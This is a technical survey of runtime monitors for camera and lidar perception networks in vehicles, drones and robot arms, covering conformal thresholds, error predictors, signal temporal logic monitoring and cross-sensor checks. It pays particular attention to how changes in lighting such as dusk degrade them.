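The choice of training examples matters, since a network makes mistakes on its own training data. One classifier used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images. These images tended to be outliers, and including them enlarged the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent over 54 test cases, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 per cent.

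Features are usually a better guide to failure than raw pixels because they depend on the network. If a network has learned to ignore brightness, images of the same street at dusk and at noon should have similar features, and no alarm is needed. But this dependence can also hide a failure. If a pedestrian's dark coat produces no edge in the early layers, the features may match those of an empty road. Empty roads are common in the training data, so the distance from the training features is small and the monitor raises no alarm.

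### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Training images are poorly suited to choosing that threshold because the network has already adapted to them. Developers therefore set aside labelled images that they do not use to train the network or the monitor. They compute the score for each image and record whether perception was adequate.

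Suppose the held-out set contains 999 frames with adequate perception and the developer accepts false alarms on 2 per cent of such frames. The developer sorts their scores from low to high and takes the 980th as the threshold. A new score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the sorted scores. Twenty of these gaps lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 20 / 1,000, or 2 per cent. This reasoning underlies a family of methods called conformal prediction.

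The calculation is valid only if the new frame comes from the same mixture of conditions as the held-out frames. If a fifth of the frames show night, a threshold can meet the 2 per cent limit on average with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent by day and 8 per cent at night. A machine that works only at night would then have four times the planned rate of false alarms. Separate thresholds for day and night would help, but dusk would still need its own data.

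Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same image on both sides. Dario and colleagues avoided this in their landing study by keeping all images of each runway on the same side.

The share of missed failures is harder to measure because it requires examples of failure. If perception fails in one frame in a thousand, 10,000 held-out frames contain about ten failures. A monitor that catches all ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, since a monitor with that rate would catch all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is at least 95 per cent takes 59 independent failures without a miss, or about 59,000 frames.

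### Three kinds of monitor on landing images

Dario and colleagues (2026) compared monitors of operating conditions, image properties and internal features on the same small YOLO detector, which had to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. It failed on 20.2 per cent of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one.

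The operating-condition monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The image monitor used the same four properties as the drone's monitor, with 1 per cent as an example limit. The feature monitor used boxes built around the outputs of the detector's last layer for correct detections only. The table shows the published results converted into rates among failed images and among good images.

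| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on good images | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Random alarms would be correct in 20.2 per cent of cases, so the first two monitors did hardly better than chance. The feature monitor did clearly better, but missed four failures in five. The image monitor also rejected 19 per cent of the test images, more than twice the 8 per cent that limits at 1 per cent would allow on the training set. The new runways and unusual positions in the test set may explain the difference, which shows that a threshold set on one dataset can work poorly on another.

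Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because the combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three unrelated monitors with the same catch rates would together catch 51 per cent of failures even if each raised its alarms at random. The result shows that the monitors raise alarms on different images, but a useful combination must also avoid raising them on images the network handles correctly.

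The study tested lighting only by artificially changing the brightness of the images. The domain required clear daylight, but the operating-condition monitor could not check for it because the dataset did not record lighting conditions. Brightening the images affected the other two monitors as follows.

| Change in brightness | Images with failures | Image properties: caught / false alarms | Internal features: caught / false alarms |
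|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28.1% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Medium | 45.1% | 99% / 98% | 28% / 16% |
| Large | 60.5% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |

The image monitor caught almost every failure because it rejected almost every image. At the largest change, the detector was still right on 39.5 per cent of the images, but the monitor discarded all of them. The researchers consider such rejection rates acceptable because these disturbances are relatively rare in practice. That may be true of sensor defects, but dusk occurs every day. The test also provides little evidence about dusk, since brightening an image resembles overexposure more than darkness and adds neither long shadows nor low sun.

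### Predicting the network's errors

One way to catch errors is to train a second model, the monitor, on examples of them. The developer runs the perception network on labelled data, marks where it failed and trains the monitor to recognise those cases from the network's internal values. In use, the monitor estimates the probability of failure without needing labels.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, apply this to a network that detects road users in three dimensions from laser-scanner (lidar) data. The network's layers consist of many channels, each of which is a map of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. For each channel c, the monitor computes five statistics over the whole map:

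s(c) = [mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile, 95th percentile]

The best version used 384 channels from two layers, or 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network processed these numbers for the current frame and the previous three, which together span 1.5 seconds. The earlier frames are meant to help because failures often develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist.

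The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes labelled twice a second. The researchers used 560 scenes for training, 140 to choose settings and 150 for the final test. They considered only road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame counted as a failure if at least one of these road users had no matching detection within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25 per cent) were failures.

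The table compares the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random failed frame receives a higher score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of good frames that trigger a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of failures.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
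| Distance to the 50 nearest good training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Using confidence as the monitor did worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects overall and therefore have a higher top score. Training a monitor on errors clearly worked better than using distance. Using four frames added a smaller and less certain gain of 0.018 in AUROC. The reported variation covers repeated training but not the choice of test scenes, and the best monitor's AUROC differed by 0.032 between the validation and test scenes. However, both versions were tested on the same scenes, so the comparison between them is fairer than that difference suggests.

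None of these monitors could safely control a vehicle alone. When the best monitor is set to detect 95 per cent of failures, only about 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15 per cent for random alarms. If it is allowed to miss half the failures, it still raises false alarms on 23.9 per cent of good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation. Its final stage takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time needed to extract the statistics.

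The monitor could also predict whether the detector would fail half a second later. The version that used three layers had an AUROC of 0.697, which fell to 0.668 at 2.5 seconds. A cyclist missed now is likely to be missed half a second later too, which makes the half-second prediction easier.

The study did not test the effect of lighting. It used lidar, which supplies its own light, and its results do not separate day from night. Similar monitors exist for camera networks, but an error predictor is itself a trained model, so a change in lighting can degrade both it and the network it monitors. If the errors it was trained on all occurred in daylight, it may not recognise a failure at dusk. Labelled dusk failures would help, although a developer could also use them to improve the perception network.

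### Rare failures and frequent alarms

The failure rates in these tests are far higher than a usable vehicle could tolerate, and rarer failures mean a larger share of false alarms, as in the earlier example of 10,000 frames. Let p be the share of frames with a failure, r the share of failures that the monitor catches and q its false-alarm rate on good frames. The probability that an alarm is correct is

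r · p / (r · p + q · (1 − p))

Suppose that the network fails on 0.1 per cent of frames, and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of these failures but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other frames. In 100,000 frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise 1,998 false alarms. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, would be correct.

At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. About 36 are failures, and the monitor catches 34 of them but also raises an alarm on about 720 good frames. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent. No monitor in the landing or lidar study came close to either rate while detecting 95 per cent of failures.

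The calculation also explains why a monitor can be useful at dusk but a nuisance at noon. If the failure rate rises to 5 per cent at dusk and the monitor's error rates stay the same, about 71 per cent of its alarms are correct. Assuming unchanged error rates is optimistic, because unfamiliar light usually raises the false-alarm rate too.

### Filtering over time

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several frames agree. The table continues the example, assuming that the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame. It counts false alarms as frames on which the rule is met.

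| Rule | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching a five-frame failure | Shortest added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single alarm | 720 | Over 99.9% | None |
| Three of the last five frames | 2.8 | 99.9% | 0.2 s |
| Three frames in a row | 0.3 | 94% | 0.2 s |

The rule greatly reduces false alarms because the probability of three independent false alarms in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. It also delays the alarm by at least two frames. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 4 metres in this time, and 8 metres if the rule is not met until the fifth frame. Longer windows suppress more false alarms but add more delay.

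Errors caused by lighting are rarely independent from one frame to the next. The 720 false-alarm frames could be 720 separate flickers or a single 72-second stretch of low sun. Filtering across frames removes nearly all the false alarms from flickers but almost none of those from low sun, because the image looks unfamiliar in every frame. Missed failures persist in the same way, since a monitor that cannot recognise a pedestrian lost in glare will probably raise no alarm until the glare ends.

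Filtering can also remove alarms for dangerous failures. A rule that requires an alarm in three consecutive frames will normally ignore a failure that lasts two, and in the road tests with simulated sunlight on a laser scanner, gaps of a few frames may have been enough to cause a collision. A developer therefore has to choose the filter window based on the shortest dangerous failure and the available stopping distance, and accept the remaining false alarms.

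## Monitors that check rules about behaviour over time

A filter that waits for three alarms in a row applies a simple rule about time. Engineers write such rules, and more complex ones, in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. An STL monitor checks whether a sequence of numbers, such as a car's distance from the lane centre in successive frames, obeys a stated rule. It does not judge whether an image looks familiar.

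### From a sentence to a margin

Take the rule "for the next two seconds, stay within 0.5 metres of the lane centre". If y is the car's sideways offset in metres, the rule in STL is

G[0,2] (|y| ≤ 0.5)

The letter G, for "globally", means "always", so the condition must hold at every moment of the next two seconds. Its counterpart F, for "finally", means "eventually", so F[0,2] (|y| ≤ 0.1) requires the car to come within 10 centimetres of the centre at least once in that time.

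Each condition has a margin. For the first rule it is 0.5 − |y|, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. The robustness value combines these margins into one number for the whole rule. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because one violation breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The table shows an illustrative run.

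| Time (s) | Offset (m) | Margin for "always within 0.5" | Margin for "eventually within 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Robustness value | | +0.08 | −0.05 |

The car obeys the first rule by 8 centimetres and breaks the second by 5 centimetres. Rules can also contain other rules. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022), a simulated car that strays 1.25 metres or more from the centre must, within five seconds, begin a five-second period in which it stays closer than that. This rule has an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always", so its value is a minimum of maxima of minima.

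A monitor is more useful if it reports how far a signal is from breaking or satisfying a rule, rather than only whether the rule is satisfied. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, give the example of a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, being 10 feet short is less worrying than being 100 feet short, although the drone hasn't yet met the requirement in either case. They also explain that if the monitor reports a positive value ε, the signal could change by up to ε and still satisfy the rule.

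However, the value does not measure duration, so a car that touches 0.42 metres once gets the same +0.08 as one that stays there for two seconds. If a rule combines an offset in metres with a speed in metres per second, the minimum compares unlike quantities, and the result depends on the units.

A more serious problem arises with rules of the form "if A, then B". Suppose a car must slow down within two seconds whenever the network reports a pedestrian ahead. If the network misses the pedestrian, the condition is never met, and the car satisfies the rule even if it doesn't slow down. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. In their example, a system must grant every request within five time units. When no request came, the ordinary value was +1, but the value for the outputs alone was infinite, which showed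 that no request had tested the system. A pedestrian monitor could use this to distinguish a car that slowed in time from one that had no reported pedestrian to slow for, but it still could not tell an empty road from a missed pedestrian.

### Computing the verdict during the run

At the start of the two seconds, the monitor has only one of the values it needs. An online monitor therefore has a third verdict besides satisfied and violated, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown". A monitor can reach these verdicts by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the final robustness value. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines the range between these bounds as all the robustness values still possible given the signal so far.

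For the lane rule, the upper bound is the smallest margin so far. If the car's offset can never exceed 3 metres, the lower bound stays at −2.5 until the window ends.

| Time (s) | New margin | Range of the final value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −2.5 to 0.30 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 to 0.25 | Undecided |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | −2.5 to 0.08 | Undecided |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | −2.5 to 0.08 | Undecided |
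| 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.08 | Satisfied |

If the monitor had received an offset of 0.62 metres after one second, the upper bound would have dropped to −0.12 and the verdict would have been "violated" at once, because no later value can raise a minimum. By contrast, a single value that meets the condition of an "eventually" rule satisfies it immediately, but the monitor can declare a violation only at the end of the time window.

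With each new frame, the monitor stores the latest estimate with its timestamp, discards estimates it no longer needs, updates the bounds and compares them with zero. At 14 frames a second, a two-second window holds 29 estimates. Dokhanchi and colleagues show that memory use stays bounded for rules that look a limited time into the future, and that computing time grows at worst with the square of the window length.

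RTAMT, a Python library for generating STL monitors, instead turns a rule about the future into one about the past and evaluates it when the window has closed, so "for the next two seconds" becomes "for the last two seconds". If the lane rule applies at every moment, this doesn't delay detection of a violation, because the last two seconds include the newest estimate. For a rule such as "respond within five seconds", the verdict comes five seconds after the trigger.

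A monitor that uses a model of the vehicle's motion can raise the alarm earlier. In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) count a rule as violated as soon as no possible sequence of commands could still satisfy it. Suppose a car must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre, and steering can change its sideways speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. If the car is 0.42 metres from the centre and drifting outwards at 0.3 metres per second, full correction stops the drift after another 0.3² / 2, or 0.045 metres, which is within the limit. At a drift of 0.5 metres per second, the car needs 0.125 metres and will cross the limit even with full correction, so the monitor raises the alarm 0.2 seconds before the crossing.

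Han and colleagues prove that their monitor produces no false or missed alarms if it has the true state and an exact model of the motion. The monitor's other verdict, "feasible", means only that some sequence of commands would satisfy the rule, and the controller may issue a different one.

### Connecting a monitor to a robot

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), where programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. RTAMT connects to ROS and to Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general tool, ROSMonitoring, which generates monitors that intercept selected messages and pass them to a separate program, the oracle. The oracle checks the rule, which engineers can write in whatever formal language they prefer. The monitor can then log the verdict and publish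 a warning, or block the message that broke the rule.

Messages from different channels may arrive in the wrong order. For example, a speed reading may arrive before an earlier lane estimate. Version 2.0 restores the order in which the nodes published them. It holds messages back until every channel in the ordering process has at least one waiting, then releases the oldest. If the camera node stops publishing, the monitor therefore stops giving verdicts on the other channels too, so a separate timeout has to detect the missing messages. The monitor should also use the time an image was exposed, not the time its estimate was published. If the network needs 70 milliseconds per image, a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 1.4 metres between exposure and publication.

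*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the framework to long-running tasks, such as "drive to this point". Blocking progress reports from such a task hides them from the program that requested it but does not stop the robot, so the monitor refuses a forbidden task before it starts or sends a cancellation afterwards. On a simulated mobile robot with an arm, the monitor allowed driving only with the arm in a safe position and refused new arm movements during the drive. The added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Simultaneous tasks could delay one another, because the monitor waits for the oracle's verdict on each message and all its channels share one connection. The tests did not measure this delay, since they ran tasks only one after another.

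### Correct logic, wrong offset

Suppose the car is 0.62 metres from the lane centre, but perception reports 0.42 because a lane marking is faint at dusk. The monitor computes 0.5 − 0.42 = +0.08 and finds the rule satisfied, although the true value is −0.12. The monitor's logic is sound, and proving that it implements STL correctly would not prevent this mistake. Dokhanchi and colleagues interpret a value of +0.08 to mean that the verdict can withstand an error of 8 centimetres, but the actual error is 20 centimetres.

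This suggests a remedy. If perception is never wrong by more than e metres, every true margin is at most e below the computed one, and the same holds for the smallest of them. For the lane rule, therefore,

true robustness ≥ computed robustness − e

The monitor can subtract e and raise an alarm whenever the result is negative.

| Error bound subtracted | Adjusted value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.08 | No |
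| 0.05 m, measured in daylight | +0.03 | No |
| 0.20 m, valid at dusk | −0.12 | Yes |

The last value equals the true one only because the error happens to be as large as the bound allows. The monitor can only narrow the offset to between 0.22 and 0.62 metres, so it cannot determine whether the rule is met. A cautious engineer treats an undecided result as an alarm.

The daylight bound is the dangerous one, because the monitor appears to allow for perception error but still raises no alarm. Using 0.20 metres all the time would avoid this, but the monitor would then raise an alarm at every reported offset above 0.30 metres, so a car that normally wanders by 0.35 metres would trigger it on a clear afternoon. Engineers could store one bound for each type of light and use the camera's exposure time and gain to choose between them. This should work in darkness, but low sun leads to short exposures,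 much like an ordinary bright day, so the monitor might select the daylight bound during glare.

Some errors are too large for any bound to help. If the network mistakes the edge of a shadow for the lane marking, its offset estimate can be wrong by a metre. The margin in this rule never exceeds 0.5 metres, so a bound of one metre would leave the alarm on permanently. Measuring the offset with a sensor that does not share the error would be more useful.

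### Predicting violations with conformal prediction

Lindemann and colleagues use recorded runs to find how much to subtract, and they apply the correction to predictions, so that the alarm can come before the car leaves its lane. They first train a network to continue a partly observed trajectory. On a separate set of k calibration runs, they let it predict the rest of each run and calculate a score:

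R = predicted robustness − actual robustness

A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the scores and take the p-th smallest as the correction C, where δ is the failure probability they accept:

p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 191st smallest score. In use, the monitor predicts the robustness value of the current run and clears it only if the prediction exceeds C. If C is 0.15 metres, for example, a prediction of +0.22 metres passes and one of +0.10 metres raises an alarm. For a new run from the same source, the true value is at least the predicted value minus C with at least 95 per cent probability. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor, although a poor predictor leads to a large C and many alarms.

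The driving test used two neural controllers that steered a simulated car through a 180-degree left bend. For each controller, the researchers recorded 1,000 runs with random starting positions and noise in the controls, and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One rule required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. For both controllers, the overestimate stayed within C in 95 of the 100 test runs, matching the theoretical guarantee. One run under the first controller passed the check and then broke the rule, and none did so under the second. These counts don't measure false alarms, so a monitor that cleared no runs would have had a perfect score for avoiding missed violations.

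The 95 per cent guarantee means that at most 5 per cent of all runs pass the check and then break the rule. If only one run in ten passes, up to half of the passing runs could still break it. The guarantee also applies only to a check at one moment chosen in advance, in this case a point in the bend. If a monitor repeats the check in every frame, the chance that at least one check passes wrongly can exceed 5 per cent.

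A second version of the method bounds the error at each future time step separately, so it can show which part of a rule is in danger. It divides δ by the number of time steps. In a test with a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for 200 steps, this allowed each step a failure probability of 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. At that level, the correction is finite only if there are at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had 5,680 runs for the aircraft but only 200 for each car controller, and they tested only the first version on the car.

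Both versions assume the trajectory up to the present is known exactly, so C covers prediction errors but not perception errors. This assumption isn't mathematically necessary. A developer could compute the predicted value from the network's own offset estimates and compare it with the true value from a precise reference measurement. C would then cover both kinds of error, but every calibration run would need reference measurements.

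### When the light differs from the calibration runs

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities. A dusk run does not meet this condition if all the calibration runs took place in daylight. Suppose C, with perception error included, is 0.05 metres. The dusk run in the lane example has a score of 0.20, so the monitor subtracts too little and clears the run, as it did with the daylight bound.

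*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to conditions that differ from the calibration runs, assuming a known limit ε on the distance between the distributions of calibration runs and new runs. One measure it uses is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If an error above 0.05 metres occurs in 5 per cent of daylight runs and 40 per cent of dusk runs, this distance is at least 0.35.

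With this measure, the correction raises the quantile level of the calibration scores from about 1 − δ to about 1 − δ + ε. For example, with 2,000 calibration runs, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, C moves from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th. The level cannot exceed 1, so the method works only if ε, the size of the shift, is smaller than δ, the failure probability that the engineer will accept. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence can allow for a shift of less than 0.05.

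That is a small shift. In the example, the new condition raised the standard deviation of the noise in an aircraft's altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet. This pushed the uncorrected method below its target of 80 per cent, while the corrected method reached it. In a second test, a simulated robot arm picked up a box whose range of starting positions had moved by one centimetre in each of two directions. The old and new ranges overlap by 95 per cent in each direction, so the total variation distance between them is 1 − 0.95², or just under 0.1.

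Changes in light can be far larger. TaxiNet's accuracy in classifying the aircraft's heading was 37 percentage points lower in dark images than in bright ones, so the distance between the two conditions is at least 0.37. A monitor calibrated in bright light and used in the dark could guarantee at most about 63 per cent, and only if someone had established the distance beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance from 800 runs in each condition. Anyone with 800 labelled runs at dusk could calibrate on them directly, without the extension. The extension is most useful for small changes whose size an engineer can bound by other means, such as slight ageing of a lamp. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the approach to rules about space as well as time.

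### Rules about the perception output

A monitor can also check whether successive estimates are consistent, for example that solid objects don't vanish and pedestrians don't jump ten metres between frames. These checks need no labels or knowledge of the true scene. Ordinary temporal logics are poorly suited to camera output because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, the language Spatio-temporal Perception Logic addresses this with rules that range over all objects in view and refer to their positions in two or three dimensions.

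A simple rule against vanishing might read, for every tracked object i:

G (cᵢ ≥ 0.7 and dᵢ ≥ 50 → F[1,3] (cᵢ ≥ 0.5))

Here c is the detector's confidence, d is the object's distance from the edge of the image in pixels, and the interval is measured in frames. If the network confidently reports an object well inside the image, it must report the object again with at least moderate confidence within the next three frames. A missing object counts as zero confidence. Any of the three frames can satisfy the "eventually", so the alarm comes only after the third. At 10 frames a second, a car moving at 20 metres a second has travelled six metres by then.

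A rule on position can respond faster. At the same speed and frame rate, the true distance to a pedestrian running at 5 metres a second changes by at most 2.5 metres per frame. An error of five pixels can make the estimated distance jump by ten metres, which breaks the rule in a single frame.

These rules work well when light changes quickly, as at a tunnel mouth, but much less well in steady darkness or glare. A rule that a detected pedestrian must be detected again never applies to a pedestrian the network never detects, and an offset that is wrong by 0.20 metres in every frame passes a consistency check. The rules can also raise false alarms when people disappear behind parked vans.

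Even a correct alarm may come too late. On the rainy night in the stop-sign simulations, the detectors' mean confidence reached 0.6 and then briefly fell below it. A rule against such drops would have raised an alarm, but by then the car was about 12 metres past the point where it should have started braking.

### Rules written with example images

Some concepts are hard to express as numbers. To check "the gripper is holding the object", an STL monitor needs another network to detect this, and that network can fail too. In May 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which replaces the extra detector with example images.

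A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content usually get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies one or more target images of the concept, and the condition holds if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest target's is at most a threshold ε. "Always" and "eventually" then work as in STL, with ε minus the distance as the margin. Methods that flag unfamiliar inputs use similar feature distances, but here the engineer chooses the reference images.

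In one example, the rule is that the gripper must not be holding the object, and it is satisfied while the distance to images of an empty gripper stays below a threshold of 0.409. Over four frames, this distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, is positive for the first three frames and about −0.02 for the last, so the monitor reports a violation just as the gripper closes on the object.

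The researchers set the threshold in two ways. The first maximises the F1 score on labelled data. This score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects). The second uses conformal prediction. It finds the largest distance among the frames that truly show the concept in each calibration run, then takes a high quantile of these distances over all runs. The monitor then has a chosen probability, here 90 per cent, of recognising every such frame in a new run. This is cautious if the concept is a hazard, but if it is a safe state, such as "the path is clear", a high threshold makes the monitor more likely to accept unsafe images.

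The first test used 100 simulated runs of a small car, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. For reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For avoiding an obstacle, which matters more for safety, it lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.92, and precision was only about 0.70 with either threshold. ETL identified the order of two successive goals correctly in every test run.

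The researchers compared ETL with two other monitors that use embeddings on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives F1 scores with the first kind of threshold.

| Monitor | Stacking blocks | Sorting blocks | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans, distance to clusters of successful images | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| logpZO, a learned density of images | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
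| ETL | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |

ETL's lead is modest, and with the conformal threshold its average drops to 0.789. On five real recordings of robot arms, ETL reached an average F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen2-VL-2B is small and dates from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of how ETL compares with current models. ETL made one error in the order of events, in a recording whose phases looked very similar.

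None of these tests changes only the light, so they don't show whether light alone can push a distance across the threshold. A change of light will almost certainly move the distance somewhat, because it changes the pixel values and few networks are completely insensitive to this, but how far depends on the network. Developers often train general-purpose image networks on artificially brightened and darkened copies of images, which encourages similar embeddings for the same scene in different light. The small car's monitor used a type of network that learns by reconstructing its input images, which requires it to preserve brightness. In the gripper example, the third frame was only 0.006 from the threshold, so even a slight effect of dusk could have reversed the verdict.

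The direction of the error depends on the rule. If the machine must stay close to a target image, such as one of a clear path, dim light that increases the distance causes a false alarm. If the machine must stay away from a target image, such as one of an obstacle, the same increase can cause a missed alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.409, and the camera's image of an obstacle is at a distance of 0.35 from the target image by day and 0.45 at dusk. The monitor raises an alarm by day but not at dusk, even though the obstacle has not moved.

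A developer can measure this effect by photographing the same scenes in different light, or in visible light and near-infrared (NIR), and comparing the distances between images of the same scene with those between safe and unsafe scenes. ETL also accepts several target images for one concept, so the developer could add examples taken at dusk and in NIR. But each extra target makes it more likely that an unrelated image will match, and the developer would need to recalibrate the threshold using new runs in the same light.

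## Monitors that compare one sensor with another

Rules about behaviour over time miss constant errors and pedestrians the network never reports. A second sensor observing the same scene can expose both, and the comparison needs no labels during the run because each sensor serves as a reference for the other. But it works only when the sensors fail at different times, and a change of light can make them fail together.

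### The steps of a cross-check

Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner (lidar), and a separate network turns the data from each into a list of objects. Before comparing the lists, the monitor has to bring them to the same moment and the same coordinates. If the lidar scan is 0.1 seconds older than the image, a car travelling at 20 metres a second has moved two metres since the scan, and the monitor has to correct the lidar's distances for this. A pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres in that time. Mounting errors matter too, since a camera turned by one degree makes an object 40 metres away appear 0.7 metres to the side.

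The monitor then discards objects outside the area that both sensors cover and matches the rest. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses an algorithm that keeps the total distance between matched objects small. For example, the camera might report pedestrians at 20 and 22 metres, and the lidar at 21.5 and 24 metres. Matching the closest two first, 22 with 21.5, would leave a pair four metres apart, for a total of 4.5 metres. Matching 20 with 21.5 and 22 with 24 gives a total of 3.5 metres.

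Antonante and colleagues measure disagreement with three tests. The first fails if the lists contain different numbers of objects, the second if a matched pair is at least 2.5 metres apart, and the third if a matched pair has different classes, such as "car" and "cyclist". If one list omits a cyclist and includes a false detection elsewhere, the first test still passes. The cyclist and the false detection would then form a pair, however, and usually fail the second test.

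When two sensors disagree, the monitor still has to decide which one is wrong, and two sensors don't provide enough information for that. If the lidar reports an object at 30 metres and the camera reports nothing, either the camera missed the object or the lidar reported one that isn't there.

When the lidar reports an object that the camera does not, known error rates can help identify which sensor is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian is present in 10 per cent of frames, the camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 40 per cent at night, and the lidar reports a false object in 1 per cent of frames. By day, camera misses cause this conflict in about 0.2 per cent of frames and lidar errors in 1 per cent, so the lidar is about five times as likely to be wrong. At night, camera misses cause it in about 4 per cent of frames, so the camera is about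 four times as likely to be wrong. An engineer who always blames the same sensor will usually be wrong in one of the two conditions. At dusk, the error rates may not be known.

### Person detections checked against lidar

In *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a monitor for a drone that looks for people near its landing site. Under a rule set in advance, the system discards the camera network's detection of a person if the lidar doesn't confirm it. The researchers wrote the rule in RTLola, a language for computing results from continuous streams of measurements, and used software to generate the monitor from it.

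A conventional image-processing program first searches the lidar's depth image for blobs, which are compact regions that stand out from their surroundings. It describes each blob as a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r. The monitor converts the circle to camera coordinates and compares it with the box that the network has drawn around a supposed person. If the box has its upper left corner at (X, Y), width W and height H, the monitor accepts it when at least one recent blob lies entirely inside:

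X < x − r and x + r < X + W

Y < y − r and y + r < Y + H

For example, a box 40 pixels wide might start at X = 300 and end at 340. A blob centred at x = 320 with a radius of 15 pixels spans 305 to 335, so it fits horizontally. If the radius is 25 pixels, the blob spans 295 to 345, and the monitor rejects the box even though the two overlap. Baumeister and colleagues plan to test other measures, including the amount of overlap.

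The network processed about three images a second and the blob program about 20. The monitor therefore kept each blob for 200 milliseconds, or about four depth images, and the system delayed the boxes slightly so that they could also match blobs that arrived later. The conversion between the two images was accurate only within a range of altitudes. Outside that range, a blob could appear beside the correct box, causing the monitor to reject a real person.

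The researchers flew the monitor on a six-rotor drone above mannequins, some partly hidden among containers. In one published frame the monitor confirmed two correct detections, and in another it rejected a false one. The paper gives no rate of false detections with or without the monitor, so the flight shows the check can run on board but not how much it helps.

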